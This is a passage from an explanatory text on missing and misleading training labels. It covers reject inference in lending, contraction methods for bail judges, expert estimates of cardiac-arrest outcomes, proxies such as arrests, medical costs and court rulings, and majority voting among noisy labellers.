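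Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 such patients from one centre in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. The outcome was usable for 1,068 of them, of whom 726 regained consciousness and survived to leave hospital and 342 did not. It was unusable for the other 1,429, more than half the total, because doctors had withdrawn or limited treatment, or because another crisis such as organ failure had intervened.

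In earlier research, three to five experts had read a summary of each of these 1,429 cases. They estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and survived to discharge if treatment had continued, choosing from seven ranges that ran from no chance to more likely than not. Shen and colleagues turned each range into a number, mostly by taking its upper end, and averaged across experts. They then trained a neural network with the penalty

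$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{observed}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(f(x_j) - \tilde{p}_j\right)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary penalty on patients with known outcomes. In the second, $f(x_j)$ is the model's probability of recovery for patient $j$, $\tilde{p}_j$ is the experts' average, $m$ is the number of patients with only expert estimates, and $\lambda$ sets how much those estimates count. A separate setting gave extra weight to patients known not to have recovered.

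In the table, AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who recovered above a random patient who didn't. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The last column is the average distance between the model's probability and the experts', for patients whose outcomes nobody knows.

| Model | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Distance from experts |
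|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, known outcomes only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 0.405 |
| Decision trees, expert estimates added | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Neural network, known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Neural network, moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Neural network, heavy weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

These models have similar AUROCs but give very different probabilities. The neural network trained on known outcomes differed from the experts by 41 percentage points on average, while the one that relied heavily on the experts differed by only 5. Since 68% of the patients with known outcomes recovered, a forecast of 68% for everyone would have a Brier score of about 0.218. The network that relied moderately on the experts did slightly worse than that, and the one that relied heavily on them did far worse because it lowered nearly everyone's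 predicted chance of recovery, including that of patients who recovered.

The heavy network also gave similarly low probabilities to patients whose chance every expert put above 1% and to patients whose chance every expert put at 1% or less. That threshold can affect whether doctors continue treatment.

Two explanations fit the gap between the experts and the models trained on known outcomes. The experts may have seen bad signs in the case summaries that were missing from the models' short list of inputs (age, heart rhythm, motor response and a few others). Or the experts may be too pessimistic because they gained their experience in hospitals where patients like these rarely get the chance to recover. The data can't show which explanation is right, and Shen and colleagues treat the estimates as expert belief, not as outcomes. Either way, reporting the two groups of patients separately seems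 clearly right.

### Guessing the outcomes of rejected applicants

Lenders have long used methods called *reject inference* to handle missing repayment histories. The crudest method is to label every rejected applicant as a default. In the example at the start, that would raise the estimated default rate from 5% to 43% and teach the model to repeat every past refusal.

In a subtler version, the bank trains a model on accepted loans, uses it to score the rejected applicants, and retrains on everyone. If the rejected applicants' files look like the accepted ones, the model gives all 400 of them the same 5% risk as the rest, and retraining changes nothing. Lenders therefore often assume that rejected applicants are riskier than their scores, and multiply the risk by some factor. Doubling it gives an overall rate of 7% and quadrupling it gives the true 11%, but the bank can't tell from its own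 records that four is the right factor.

Data from outside the bank can help. A credit bureau may have a record that an applicant the bank refused got a loan elsewhere and repaid it. Such records cover only the refused applicants whom another lender accepted, perhaps on different terms.

*Does reject inference really improve the performance of application scoring models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2004) could test its question because it used data from a lender that had accepted almost everyone for a time. A model trained only on applicants who would normally have got a loan did slightly worse than one trained on all applicants, and reweighting brought no real improvement. A good method would help more at a lender that normally turns down most applicants, but such a lender also has less data for building one.

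### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

One judge might jail a person whom another would release. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this disagreement in a method called *contraction*, which compares a model with human judges using only observed outcomes.

Suppose the most lenient judge in a court sees 1,000 defendants and releases 900, of whom 180 fail to return for trial. The analyst ranks those 900 by the model's predicted risk and counts the riskiest 100 as jailed. If 50 of those 100 had failed to return, the remaining 800 include 130 failures. A stricter judge also sees 1,000 defendants and releases 800, of whom 150 fail to return. At the same release rate, the model would have led to 20 fewer failures.

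The comparison is fair only if the two judges saw similar defendants, as they do when cases are assigned at random. The file doesn't need to contain everything the judges knew. But the comparison can't evaluate a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge, and it becomes unreliable if that judge heard few cases.

The same research group applied the idea to New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), using records on 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. The judge in each case depended on who was working that day. The outcome was failure to appear in court, the only risk New York judges were supposed to consider.

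Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges rank defendants differently from the model. If the rankings matched, a stricter judge would jail everyone whom a lenient judge jails and then the riskiest of the rest. The researchers sorted judges into five groups by leniency. The second most lenient group jailed more defendants than the most lenient group, and could have drawn all the extra ones from the riskiest 12%, but only a third came from there. Compared with the most lenient group, stricter judges jailed an extra 13 defendants in every 100 and reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. They could have achieved the same reduction with an extra 6.3 in every 100 by jailing in order of predicted risk.

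Those figures depend only on jailing more people from a group whose outcomes are known. The study's best-known estimates are that letting the model decide every case could cut failures by about 25% at the same jailing rate, or cut jailing by about 42% with no more failures. That would mean releasing some people whom judges had jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes from similar defendants who went free. This relies on the reweighting assumption again, although the results held up qualitatively under fairly extreme assumptions about what the judges knew that wasn't in the file.

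The researchers also tested whether the judges' unrecorded information improved their decisions. They trained a model to predict judges' decisions from the file alone, then ranked defendants for release by its predictions. The model outperformed the real judges by a wide margin, so whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern was probably mostly noise. Results were similar overall in a national dataset, where the outcome also included re-arrest, an imperfect record of crime. Unrecorded information may be more useful to loan officers or emergency doctors, who may learn more from meeting someone.

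Contraction tests a finished model. Chen and colleagues ask when differences between decision-makers are enough to train one. Return to the bank, where all the files look alike, and add a second loan officer who sees a similar set of 1,000 applicants. This officer accepts 800, and 60 default. With $D$ for the decision to lend, $Y$ for default and $Z$ for the officer, the estimate for two officers is

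$$\frac{E[DY \mid Z=2] - E[DY \mid Z=1]}{E[D \mid Z=2] - E[D \mid Z=1]} = \frac{0.06 - 0.03}{0.80 - 0.60} = 15\%$$

The true rate is 11%. The formula gives the default rate among the extra 200 people whom the second officer accepted, who may differ from the other applicants. It gives the rate for all applicants only if, among people with the same file, the officers' differences in leniency are unrelated to the unrecorded facts that predict default. Chen and colleagues call conditions of this kind overly strong.

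Chen and colleagues instead work with a range of possible default rates. Based on the first officer's records alone, the true rate is between 3%, if none of the 400 rejected applicants would have defaulted, and 43%, if all of them would have. The second officer's records narrow the range to between 6% and 26%. They then train a classifier to do as well as possible in the worst case within such a range. The resulting classifier is cautious, but it doesn't depend on a guess about the rejected applicants.

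Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers can mislead if they also differ in skill. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an invented example of three judges in negligence cases. The judge who finds the most people liable, 59%, catches 95% of the negligent and wrongly blames 5% of the careful. The judge who finds the fewest liable, 51%, catches 55% and wrongly blames 45%. Reading the gap between 59% and 51% as a difference in strictness would be a serious mistake, because the first judge is far more accurate. Similarly, if the most lenient bail judge is unusually good at choosing whom to jail, contraction credits the model with that judge's skill. Kleinberg and colleagues report evidence that this was not a problem in New York.

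### Treating consistent decisions as labels

When judges all jail the same kind of defendant, there are no similar released defendants to compare them with. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the judges' agreement in place of the missing outcome. They first train a model to predict the human decision, which is on record for every case. Where the predicted chance of observing an outcome falls below a small cut-off, such as 5%, they use the human decision as the label. They then train a second model on these labels and the observed outcomes, and can reweight the cases above the cut-off.

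Researchers tested the method on data covering 47,305 children from calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which reports to investigate. If they investigate, the records show whether the authorities removed the child from the home within two years. Adding the workers' confident decisions as labels made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because workers' decisions to turn calls away were rarely predictable enough for the method to add many labels.

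The gain was large in a second test with partly invented labels. A model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on the cases that workers had confidently turned away, and the extra labels fixed this. However, the researchers had constructed the test's labels so that confident workers were always right, which is the method's main assumption. The test therefore shows only that the method works if that assumption is true.

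*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to records in which only one expert saw each case. The researchers estimate how much each expert's past decisions influence a prediction. If the prediction is confident and draws on many experts' decisions, they infer that the experts would agree. On the hotline data, this improved precision for children whom workers considered at high risk but whose cases need not end in removal from the home.

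They also warn that experts can be consistent because they share a mistaken belief. If every loan officer refuses people from a certain neighbourhood, the method labels all those applicants as defaulters, and a model can then repeat the refusals with apparent statistical support. Comparing decision rates across groups can raise suspicion without settling whether the experts were right. The method is safest where somebody has checked the experts' rule by other means.

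### Filling in labels and correcting for who got tested

A *pseudo-label* is a label that a model assigns to an unlabelled case and a developer then uses for training. Chang and Wiens designed a version to correct for the practice of recording untested patients as healthy in medical data. If doctors test women less often than men for heart disease, more sick women are labelled healthy, and a model trained on those labels will recommend fewer tests for women.

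The method starts with a disease model trained on tested patients only, and a separate model of each patient's chance of getting a test. It then repeats two steps until the results settle:

1. Tested patients keep their results. Each untested patient gets the disease model's current probability as a pseudo-label.
2. The disease model trains again on everyone, with an extra penalty that compares the recorded label with the predicted chance of disease multiplied by the chance of a test.

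For an untested patient with pseudo-label $q$, predicted risk $\hat{y}$ and chance of testing $\hat{t}$, the extra penalty is $-q\log(1-\hat{y}\hat{t})$. If $q$ and $\hat{y}$ are both 0.3, the penalty is about 0.094 for a patient who had a 90% chance of being tested and 0.009 for one who had a 10% chance. So the method lowers predicted risk most where testing was likely, and leaves it comparatively high in groups that doctors tend not to test. If the chance of testing is zero, the penalty is also zero and the model's own guess stays unchanged.

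Chang and Wiens tested this on invented data and on real hospital records, using the records to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They simulated which patients were tested, so they knew the hidden labels. Their method narrowed the performance gap between groups while ranking patients about as well as the alternatives. It assumes that the recorded facts, together with group membership, account for who got tested. That assumption fails if a doctor orders a test because a patient looks grey and the record doesn't mention it, just as it failed with the phone calls at the bank.

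### Buying the missing labels

The direct remedy is to change some decisions and observe the outcomes. If the bank lends to 100 of the 400 rejected applicants, chosen by lot, about 20 should default. The bank can then estimate the default rate for all applicants at 11%, with a margin of about three percentage points. What the officers heard on the phone doesn't bias this estimate, because it played no part in choosing the 100. If a default costs $6,000 and a repaid loan earns $1,000, the 100 loans lose about $40,000 overall. For a large lender, that may be a cheap way to find out whether its rules work.

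*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) works out how long a lender should keep paying for such information. In its simplified model, all applicants look the same, and the lender learns their repayment rate only by lending. Suppose the lender breaks even at 80% repayment, and seven of its first nine borrowers (78%) have repaid. The tenth loan isn't worth making on its own, but a lender that cares nearly as much about future loans as about this one should make it, because a good result could lead to years of profitable lending and a bad one costs little. The best rule therefore starts lenient and tightens towards 80% as evidence builds up. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) describes how fast it tightens.

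Under this rule the lender may eventually stop lending, and so stop learning. A creditworthy group with unlucky early results could then be shut out permanently. Wei finds that a lender that cares about its average return over an unlimited future, without discounting later years, should always give applicants some chance of acceptance. This seems the better guide for a public body, or for any lender worried about unfairly excluding people it knows little about.

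Tax authorities already collect labels this way. The US Internal Revenue Service audits a random sample of individual returns as well as suspicious ones. The targeted audits show how often suspicion was justified, and the random ones also uncover problems in returns that didn't look suspicious. A bank can similarly ask analysts to examine a random sample of transfers that raised no alert. The labels are imperfect in both cases, because auditors overlook some hidden income and analysts can't prove that money is clean. But an audit lets the authority obtain labels without having to allow a crime.

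Random lending is harder to defend. An applicant who defaults can lose savings and access to credit, and lenders in many countries have a duty to check that borrowers can afford their loans. But 80 of those 100 applicants would repay, and they get loans that the ordinary rules would have wrongly refused. A lender can reduce the harm by making smaller loans, or by randomising only among people just below its cut-off. With the second option, the lender learns little about applicants further below the cut-off, where its rules may be just as wrong.

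In medicine, whether researchers can randomise depends on the intervention. Randomly offering a low-risk test to consenting patients, when doctors disagree about who needs it, is an ordinary clinical trial. Catheterisation carries more risk, so researchers would need a stronger reason to think patients might benefit. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that people want evidence about a new system in places where they currently trust only humans to decide, but the existing data come from those humans' decisions.

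Hospitals should not randomly choose which patients stay on life support after a cardiac arrest, because that would override what patients and families want. They could still agree to wait longer before judging that a patient has no chance, if the family is willing, and they could study places that rarely withdraw treatment. Both would reveal some outcomes that withdrawing treatment now hides, although patients in those places may differ and many patients kept on life support will die anyway.

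## Do court rulings, arrests and medical bills record what the model should predict?

Even if every missing outcome were available, a developer could still train a model to predict the wrong thing. Rulings, arrests and medical bills are plentiful, and developers use them as labels because they are easy to get. But a ruling may differ from what the law requires, arrests may not match the crimes people commit, and a bill may not reflect how much care a patient needs.

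### Forecasting a court and applying the law

Past rulings are good labels for predicting what a court will probably do, which is what a client deciding whether to sue wants to know. The judge who hears the case wants to know what the law requires, and past rulings are good labels for that only as far as earlier judges got the law right.

A court's ruling can differ greatly from the legally correct answer. In an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn, which *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) later repeated, 31 US federal judges decided an appeal against a conviction for aiding war crimes. Each judge saw one of four versions, which differed in the precedent supplied and in the defendant's character. One defendant regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, while the other ridiculed the tribunal. Spamann and Klöhn considered these differences in character legally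 irrelevant, although remorse could arguably bear on intent. When the precedent supported conviction, all the judges who saw the unsympathetic defendant upheld his conviction, but only 40% of those who saw the sympathetic defendant did.

Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o, a 2024 language model from OpenAI. When asked to decide it, GPT-4o upheld the two convictions in 96% and 100% of runs. When asked how many of 25 federal judges would uphold each conviction, it predicted 18 both times. GPT-4o followed the precedent closely but predicted the judges' decisions poorly. Only about eight judges saw each version, so the 40% is a rough figure, but the gap is too large to be due to chance alone.

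### One case with two answer keys

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a more ordinary dispute that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving. Her damages for pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life come to $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska doesn't, so the judge has to decide which state's law applies.

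The court sits in either Wyoming or South Dakota, depending on the version. Wyoming's fixed rule is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which the judge looks for the state whose ties to the dispute matter most and uses that state's law. The experimenters took this to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic, which made eight versions. GPT-5 received the judges' materials word for word and decided each version 25 times.

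GPT-5 chose the correct law in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges showed a significant preference for the sympathetic party.

"Correct" here means the answer that the experimenters built into each version, since no court ever ruled on the case. Real disputes have no such answer fixed in advance. The answer is less certain for South Dakota, because its standard leaves room for discretion and Posner and Saran are not sure that it requires the law of the shared home state. Averaged over the versions, judges gave the expected answer about 77% of the time for Wyoming and 45% for South Dakota, but some of the South Dakota "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the label.

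The judges also favored Nebraska law, which has no cap. They chose it 69% of the time, although it was the expected answer in only 54% of their cases. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges dislike capping an injured person's compensation.

Now suppose a developer had used the judges' decisions as labels instead. The scores follow from the figures above:

| Way of answering | Matches the experimenters' answer | Matches the judges' decisions |
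|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 52% |
| Always "Nebraska", without reading the file | 54% | 69% |

When programs are scored against court rulings, one that ignores the law scores higher than one that always follows it, so a developer who wanted a legal adviser would pick the wrong program.

### Why rulings make a poor answer key

Most disputes never reach a ruling on who was right. For *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) collected 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states. According to the filings, 34% of the cases settled, plaintiffs won 22% and plaintiffs lost 44%. The losses include cases that courts dismissed on procedural grounds. The settlement share depends on the courts and on how settlement is defined. An earlier study they cite found a share of about two-thirds in two federal districts. They also note that the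 codes courts use to record how cases ended are frequently wrong.

The disputes that do reach judgment are an unrepresentative sample. Priest and Klein explained why in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). Let $p_P$ be the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff wins, $p_D$ the defendant's estimate of the same chance, $J$ the sum at stake, and $C$ the amount that the two sides would save between them by settling. They go to trial when

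$$(p_P - p_D)\,J > C$$

Trials tend to involve close cases. If $100,000 is at stake and settling saves $30,000, the two sides will go to trial only if their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by more than 30 percentage points. They expect much the same result in a clear case, so they settle. But when the case is close, small differences in how they read the evidence can lead to very different estimates.

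Imagine 1,000 injury claims. The law clearly favours the plaintiff in 700 and the defendant in 100, and the other 200 are close. If only the close claims go to trial and each side wins half, the court records show plaintiffs winning 50% of the time, even though they had the better case in 700 of the 800 clear claims. A model trained on the judgments would learn nothing from those 800, although they are the kind most clients bring to a lawyer.

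Lera and colleagues report that earlier studies support the idea of selection but not a uniform 50% win rate. In their own data, settled cases supplied about a quarter of the documents with the most predictable outcomes, more than half of those with low to intermediate uncertainty, and about a third of the least predictable. Part of this pattern comes from how they measured uncertainty, but many clear cases probably do end in default or dismissal without bargaining. State courts handle many small claims by companies against people without lawyers. If a debt collector wins because the defendant never replied, the label "plaintiff won" doesn't show that the defendant owed the money.

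Higher courts also reverse lower ones. The war crimes experiment drew on the real case of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav general convicted at trial in 2011. The appeals chamber overturned his conviction in 2013 because prosecutors had not shown that he "specifically directed" his aid towards crimes. His label in a dataset would therefore depend on whether it was built before or after the appeal. In 2014 the same chamber rejected the legal basis for his acquittal when it held in another case that specific direction was not required.

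Judges with identical files disagree too. In one South Dakota version of the car accident case, only 54% gave the expected answer. Some decisions also contradict the judge's own reasons. Three of the 31 judges in the war crimes experiment voted to reverse the conviction after writing reasons that supported upholding it. The judges had only an hour, so this probably happens less often in real courts.

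Researchers can also give a model the answer by accident. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) describes a review by Medvedeva and McBride of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 (7%) really did. A common fault was to predict the verdict from the text of the final judgment, which contains the verdict. Even with the verdict removed, a judgment is a poor substitute for the original case file, because judges tend to describe the facts that support the decision they have reached.

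Much legal work never comes before a court. When a lawyer warns that a contract clause is probably void, the client may delete it. The advice is confidential, nobody sues, and no ruling shows whether the lawyer was right. Developers who test models on such work often judge them against written criteria instead.

### If the ruling is the truth

A defender of rulings can reply that a court's decision settles the parties' rights rather than just reporting them. If a court orders a driver to pay $750,000 and the time for appeal runs out, the driver owes $750,000, even if a legal scholar disagrees with the ruling. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defined law as a prediction of what courts will do. *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) quotes the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato, who extended this idea by proposing to treat a numerical forecast of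 the court's decision as the law.

Court rulings are defensible labels for forecasting, because an insurer deciding how much money to set aside wants to know how a case will end, even if the judge makes a mistake. Lera and colleagues built a system for that purpose. A language model extracts facts from each filing, and a second model, made of decision trees, compares the case with similar earlier ones and estimates the chances of a win, a loss and a settlement. The system used only documents filed before the outcome. On later cases it was right for 61% of documents, compared with 45% for always guessing settlement. It was right 95–97% of the time when it gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance, which it did for only about one document in twenty.

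The defence is much weaker for a model that advises judges. A judge who asks what the law requires gets little help from a forecast of what similar judges will do. Appeals also make sense only if a court's ruling can be wrong, and a final ruling binds the parties even if it is wrong.

Posner and Saran argue that judges who depart from the letter of the law may be improving it, so a model that follows the rules perfectly may be a worse judge. They point out that GPT-4o decided the war crimes case much as law students did, and few people think that students make better judges than professionals. The comparison with students seems weak, because students could apply a precedent more faithfully in a written exercise and still be worse at running a trial or weighing a witness. But Posner and Saran are right that the experiment can't show who decided better. That depends on what judges are for,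 which a developer has to decide before choosing a label.

### Arrest as a stand-in for offending

Over 60% of the US population lives in places where judges use risk-assessment tools, Liu and colleagues report. Before a trial, such tools estimate whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. But nobody has a full record of crimes, so the usual label for the second outcome is a new arrest. Like other bail outcomes, it is visible only for defendants whom a judge releases. It also depends on the police. Leaving wrongful arrests aside,

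$$P(\text{arrest}) = P(\text{offence}) \times P(\text{arrest} \mid \text{offence})$$

and a model trained on arrests can't separate the two factors.

Two neighbourhoods might each have 1,000 people, 100 of whom use illegal drugs. Police patrol the first heavily and arrest 20 of its users, but arrest only 5 in the second. A model trained on these arrests will rate people in the first neighbourhood as four times as risky. Testing it on held-out arrests won't reveal the mistake, because the same patrols produced them. If the police then use the model to plan patrols, the gap in arrests may widen the next year.

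In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac compared police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Estimated use was spread fairly evenly over the city, while recorded drug crimes clustered in poorer, mostly non-white areas. When they ran a published predictive-policing algorithm on the police records, it would have sent patrols back to those areas and targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. People may not report their drug use honestly, and police may be responding to street dealing more than to use, but the comparison is still strong evidence that drug arrests are a poor measure of who uses drugs.

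Many violent crime cases start with a victim's report rather than a police patrol. *Race and the Probability of Arrest* (D'Alessio and Stolzenberg, 2003) compared arrests in 17 US states with the offenders victims had described to police. White offenders were somewhat more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for robbery and assault, with no notable difference for rape. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato et al., 2021) studied violent crimes in 16 states and found that racial gaps varied in size and direction by type of crime, and that arrest rates varied widely from place to place. Neither study covers unreported crimes.

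So a developer can't fix arrest labels by multiplying one group's figures by a constant. Predicting only arrests for violent crimes avoids much of the influence of patrols, but these arrests are rarer, so the model has fewer examples to learn from.

### Medical bills as a stand-in for need

Many US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nurses and appointments. Each place is expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need one most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used piece of this software at a large academic hospital, using a sample of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

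The program used a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict the cost of the patient's care the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients with the top 3% of scores for the extra care and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

At the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score. But the program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Comparing the predictions with recorded costs would therefore have revealed little wrong.

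The fault was in using the cost of care as the label for illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year on average. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, time off work, distrust of the health system and how doctors treat Black patients. A program that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are, and better cost predictions would not help.

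Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model rated highest. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs captured | Share of all chronic conditions captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
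| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The choice of label almost doubled the share of Black patients among the patients ranked highest, even though all three labels sound reasonable and all three models found patients who were both ill and expensive to treat.

The researchers also simulated filling the same number of places in the programme using predictions alone. Black patients made up 19.2% of those actually enrolled. They would have made up 17.2% if the places had gone to the patients with the highest predicted costs, and 29.2% if they had gone to those with the worst predicted health, so doctors' discretion had corrected only a little of the problem.

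The study's best-known figure is larger. The share of Black patients above the automatic cut-off would rise from 17.7% to 46.5% if healthier white patients above the cut-off were swapped for sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The researchers calculated this from the swaps, without retraining a model, so it doesn't show how much retraining would change the share.

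A count of chronic conditions is a proxy too. A condition appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who rarely see a doctor may look healthier than they are. If Black patients go undiagnosed more often, the study understates the gap. Extra nursing also does not always help the sickest patients most. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals assume it does.

Changing the label still clearly helped. The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

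### Asking the patient

Obermeyer and colleagues changed the model's prediction target from a financial record to clinical ones. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson et al., 2021) used the patient's own account as the target instead of a clinical judgment.

Radiologists grade knee arthritis by looking for signs such as narrowed joints and bony growths on an X-ray. Black patients report more pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from causes outside the knee, such as stress. Or the grading system, which researchers developed decades ago in British populations, may miss some kinds of damage.

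A model trained to copy radiologists' grades could not distinguish between these explanations, because it would miss whatever the grades miss. Pierson and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict reported pain from the X-ray alone. The network's predictions accounted for 43% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 9% for radiologists' grades. This suggests that the X-rays contain signs of painful damage that the standard grades leave out. This matters for treatment because doctors use severity grades when deciding who should have a knee replacement.

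Reported pain is also an imperfect label, because people use pain scales differently and pain can have causes that surgery can't fix. Training on X-rays limits this problem, since the network can use only what is in the image. But other researchers have shown that networks can often infer a patient's race from an X-ray, so a developer would need to check that the predictions reflect joint damage rather than just membership of a group that reports more pain.

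Pain was a good label because relieving it is a main purpose of treating knee arthritis. A patient's report of pain would be a poor label for early melanoma, which usually doesn't hurt. So the better source of labels is sometimes the patient and sometimes the expert.

### Separating a bad label from a missing one

To tell these problems apart, Guerdan and colleagues draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. It links the recorded facts, the facts only the decision-maker knew, the decision, the true outcome $Y^*$ and the recorded proxy $Y$. They use it to identify five possible faults.

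| Fault | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The record differs from the outcome that matters | Cost in place of medical need |
| Intervention effects | The decision changes the outcome | Extra nursing keeps a high-risk patient out of hospital, so the patient looks low-risk |
| Selective labels | Only one decision reveals the outcome | Repayment is unknown for rejected applicants |
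| Selection bias | Past decisions leave some groups over- or under-represented | Few records of released defendants from a group that judges usually jail |
| Confounding | Unrecorded facts affected both the decision and the outcome | What the loan officer heard on the phone |

The last four arise only when a decision can affect the outcome, but measurement error can arise anywhere. For example, a radiologist's grade doesn't change the knee, so the last four don't apply, but the grade can still be a poor measure of painful damage.

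Missing labels and labels that measure the wrong thing need different remedies. The hospital had a bill for every patient, so no labels were missing. Reweighting the patients or enrolling some at random would not have made the bills measure medical need. Releasing defendants at random would likewise reveal more re-arrests, but it would not show which crimes the police had missed. Lawsuits have both problems, since many cases settle without a ruling and the rulings that are available may misstate the law.

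Measurement error can also be mainly in one direction. In the child-abuse hotline data, removal from home is a sign of serious risk, but many at-risk children stay with their families, who get other help. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that a model trained on removals could lead call workers to investigate mainly cases likely to end in removal and overlook children whom milder help would protect.

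### Testing a proxy

A developer can't check a proxy against an outcome that nobody recorded, but can still look for signs that it is a bad one.

Comparing several proxies is often the easiest test. The developer trains a model on one proxy and checks how well it predicts the others, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with costs and chronic conditions. Guerdan and colleagues call this "outcome cross-validation". It works best when the proxies have different weaknesses. Arrests, charges and convictions will probably agree quite well, but all three usually begin with a police officer's decision, so they may share the same errors. Comparing them with a victim survey would be more useful, though surveys have errors too.

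Good average agreement can hide a difference between groups, so the developer should also check whether, among people with the same score, one group is sicker or more dangerous than another on a better measure. That measure has to be different from the one the model was trained to predict, because the cost model passed this test when the researchers compared patients' costs. A hospital could fully examine a few hundred patients chosen at random from each group. This would cost far less than examining everyone, and it would also find illnesses that no doctor had diagnosed.

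Where no better measure exists, a sensitivity analysis shows how inaccurate the proxy would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose 30% of one group and 20% of another are re-arrested within two years. If police catch 60% of reoffenders in the first group and 40% in the second, the true reoffending rate is 50% in both. The apparent difference therefore disappears if reoffenders in the first group are one and a half times as likely to be caught. That is easy to believe for drug offences in a heavily patrolled area, but victims' reports make it much less likely for robbery.

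A developer can also ask what would change the proxy without changing the target. A hospital that raises its prices increases every patient's cost without making anyone sicker. Extra patrols can double drug arrests while drug use stays the same. Researchers can sometimes test this experimentally, as Spamann and Klöhn did when they kept the law fixed and changed the defendant's character.

A patient's need for care can also rise without producing a medical bill, for example when the patient falls ill but can't get an appointment.

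## Can several unreliable labellers produce a reliable label?

Having several specialists examine every case in a large training set costs too much, so developers often combine several cheaper labels for each case. The labellers may be students, paid online workers, keyword rules or language models, and none of them needs to be very accurate alone. How much combining their labels improves accuracy depends mostly on whether the labellers make different mistakes.

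### How much voting helps

Suppose three labellers each give the right yes-or-no answer on 80% of cases, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right on 51.2% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and exactly two are right on another 38.4%, so a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as voters are added, provided their mistakes are independent and each is right more than half the time.

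Now suppose every labeller gets the same 10% of cases wrong, such as X-rays on which a rib hides the tumour. To be right 80% of the time overall, each labeller must be right on 88.9% of the other cases. A majority vote of three labellers is then right on 96.6% of those cases, which is 86.9% of all cases.

| Labellers | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, all fail on the same 10% |
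|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |

The shared mistakes reduce the vote's accuracy by less than three percentage points with three labellers and by eight with nine. Adding more labellers cannot raise the accuracy above 90%.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

A simple vote gives a careless labeller as much weight as a careful one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each labeller's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes the data used in the 1979 paper. Five anaesthetists graded the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale, working from a standard form. One of them graded every form three times, several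 weeks apart.

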